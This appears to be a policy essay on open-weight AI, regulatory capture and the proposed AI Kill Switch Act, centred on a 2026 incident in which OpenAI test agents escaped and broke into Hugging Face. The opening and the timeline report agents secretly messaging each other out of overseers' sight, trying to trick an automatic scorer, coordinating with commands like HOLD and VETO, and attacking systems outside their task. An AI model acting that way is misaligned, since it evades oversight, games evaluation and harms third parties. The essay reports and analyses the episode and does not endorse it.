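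Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for the evaluator METR. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments and complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and the group adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked, though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

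That is a plan in any ordinary sense of the word. Teare may still be right that the model wasn't conscious, but a company whose servers are under attack doesn't need to settle that. He has a stronger case that the goal came from people, since people wrote the test. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, says the model was "just trying to finish its homework". Ted Lieu is a Democratic congressman who wants the power to shut such models down, so he wasn't trying to help Teare's case. In August, after the break-in, Keen quoted Teare as still calling AI "a tool created by humans".

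The larger difficulty for open weights is that the argument, even if entirely true, addresses only the fear that AI will act on its own. The main fear about open weights is misuse, and Rauch's list also included malicious actors. If the dangers are human, it matters a great deal which humans have the model, and publishing the weights makes it available to all of them. In Teare's prison metaphor, whoever downloads the weights decides which doors to open. Kitchen knives and explosives are both dangerous because of what people do with them, but governments regulate explosives much more strictly because one person can do so much more harm with them.

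### Who benefits from the rules

Teare's second argument is about *regulatory capture*, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. He starts from a general suspicion, recorded in Keen's notes on the Rauch episode, that a business grows up around the doubts about any big new technology. He thinks this happened with nuclear power and climate change, but he grants that the fears "wouldn't sell if they weren't reasonable".

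He applied this to the closed labs in June 2026, after the Commerce Department had told OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed government approval for who could buy their frontier models, though the arrangement was officially voluntary. Keen On's *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!* quotes Teare as saying that the companies had invited the government in and it now behaved as if it owned "the door, the guest list, the schedule, and the product roadmap". As Keen summarises the editorial, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had spent over a year raising false alarms about their own technology, hoping government involvement would keep competitors out.

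The rules of June 2026 hurt the leading labs and, if anything, helped their open competitors. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Graylin and Rosenwasser describe. Anthropic then took both offline. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who pointed out how much delay hurts a lab with only a few months' lead. The Chinese open models faced no such delay.

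The evidence about the companies' motives is mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024, although the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that amendments had limited the bill's key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". OpenAI also signed the July letter. Anthropic didn't, and Amodei wants mandatory safety testing. Expensive testing could well entrench large firms, because Anthropic could easily absorb a $20 million cost that would bankrupt a small startup.

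Others have applied the capture argument directly to open models. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would "rather not have to try to compete with open source". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, made a similar accusation, though Meta had its own interest in the matter. The capture argument is a good reason to read a proposed rule closely, but it can't show whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

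### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill that Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July is a suitable rule to examine. Keen writes in his summary of that week's conversation that Anthropic and OpenAI back the bill, "cynically seeking to set their current market dominance in stone". He doesn't make clear whether this is Teare's view or his own.

The public list of supporters doesn't confirm this. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists advocacy groups, including ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, but no AI company. The companies could be supporting the bill privately. Keen may also have confused the bill with the safety testing that Amodei has actually called for.

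Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company must be able to stop its model, cut off users and shut the whole thing down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security can order it to do so after a serious incident. The bill applies to a company only if all of these are true:

- The model took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop.
- The company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar.
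- The company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

A lab that only publishes its model weights for free earns nothing from them and falls outside the bill. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the newsletter writer thezvi calls open models "exempt three times over". That makes it hard to see the bill as a way to entrench Anthropic and OpenAI, since it puts duties on them but not on startups or open-weight labs.

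Meta's position is less clear, because it sells access to Muse Spark and also publishes the weights. If those sales passed $500 million, Meta would have to be able to shut the model down. It could switch off its own servers but couldn't stop downloaded copies, and the bill doesn't specify whether the requirement covers those copies. The Secretary must update the definitions every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available. A later definition could therefore cover open models, whose developers couldn't comply.

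The bill may not cover the event its sponsors cite. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began as a test. The model mainly responsible was also an internal one that OpenAI didn't sell. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but the sponsors would do better to settle the point in the bill.

Thezvi thinks a law can't leave everyone free to publish any model and also prevent catastrophes that a published model might cause. The Kill Switch Act leaves people free to publish, so it does almost nothing about the risks of open weights.

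### Who caught the break-in

Teare's third argument is that government can't keep up with technology, and his example was the break-in itself. According to Keen, he said that OpenAI "caught, stopped, and reported it faster than any regulator could". OpenAI's technical report gives a different picture:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal server. They decide the test can continue. |
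| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the server, and shuts it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
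| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) said so in its first statement, the same week Teare spoke, though it added that its own security team had also noticed strange activity. OpenAI reported its part quickly once it had made the connection. METR's investigators weren't asked to examine OpenAI's response. They found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but they don't know why.

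So a private company did act before any regulator, but that company was the victim of the break-in. OpenAI had a warning two weeks beforehand and let the test continue, which is a reason to want someone outside OpenAI to have a say.

OpenAI's part of the example doesn't apply to open weights. By 23 July it had locked away the internal model's weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. If it had published the weights, it would have received no alerts from other people's computers and been unable to shut down the copies running there. Hugging Face's part does apply, because its staff contained the attack without knowing which model was behind it. An open-weight model also helped them understand the attack, which makes the episode a better argument for open weights than the one Teare drew from it.

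Good defenders can limit the damage from a published model only if they have the staff and computers to do what Hugging Face did. Everyone else has to be protected before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. The test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss is a reasonable start. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for the worst uses, then compared it with what people could already download. Most open-weight models would probably pass. A developer should hold back a model that would let many more people carry out a biological attack, even if a competitor might publish something similar a few months later, because those months give defenders time to prepare.
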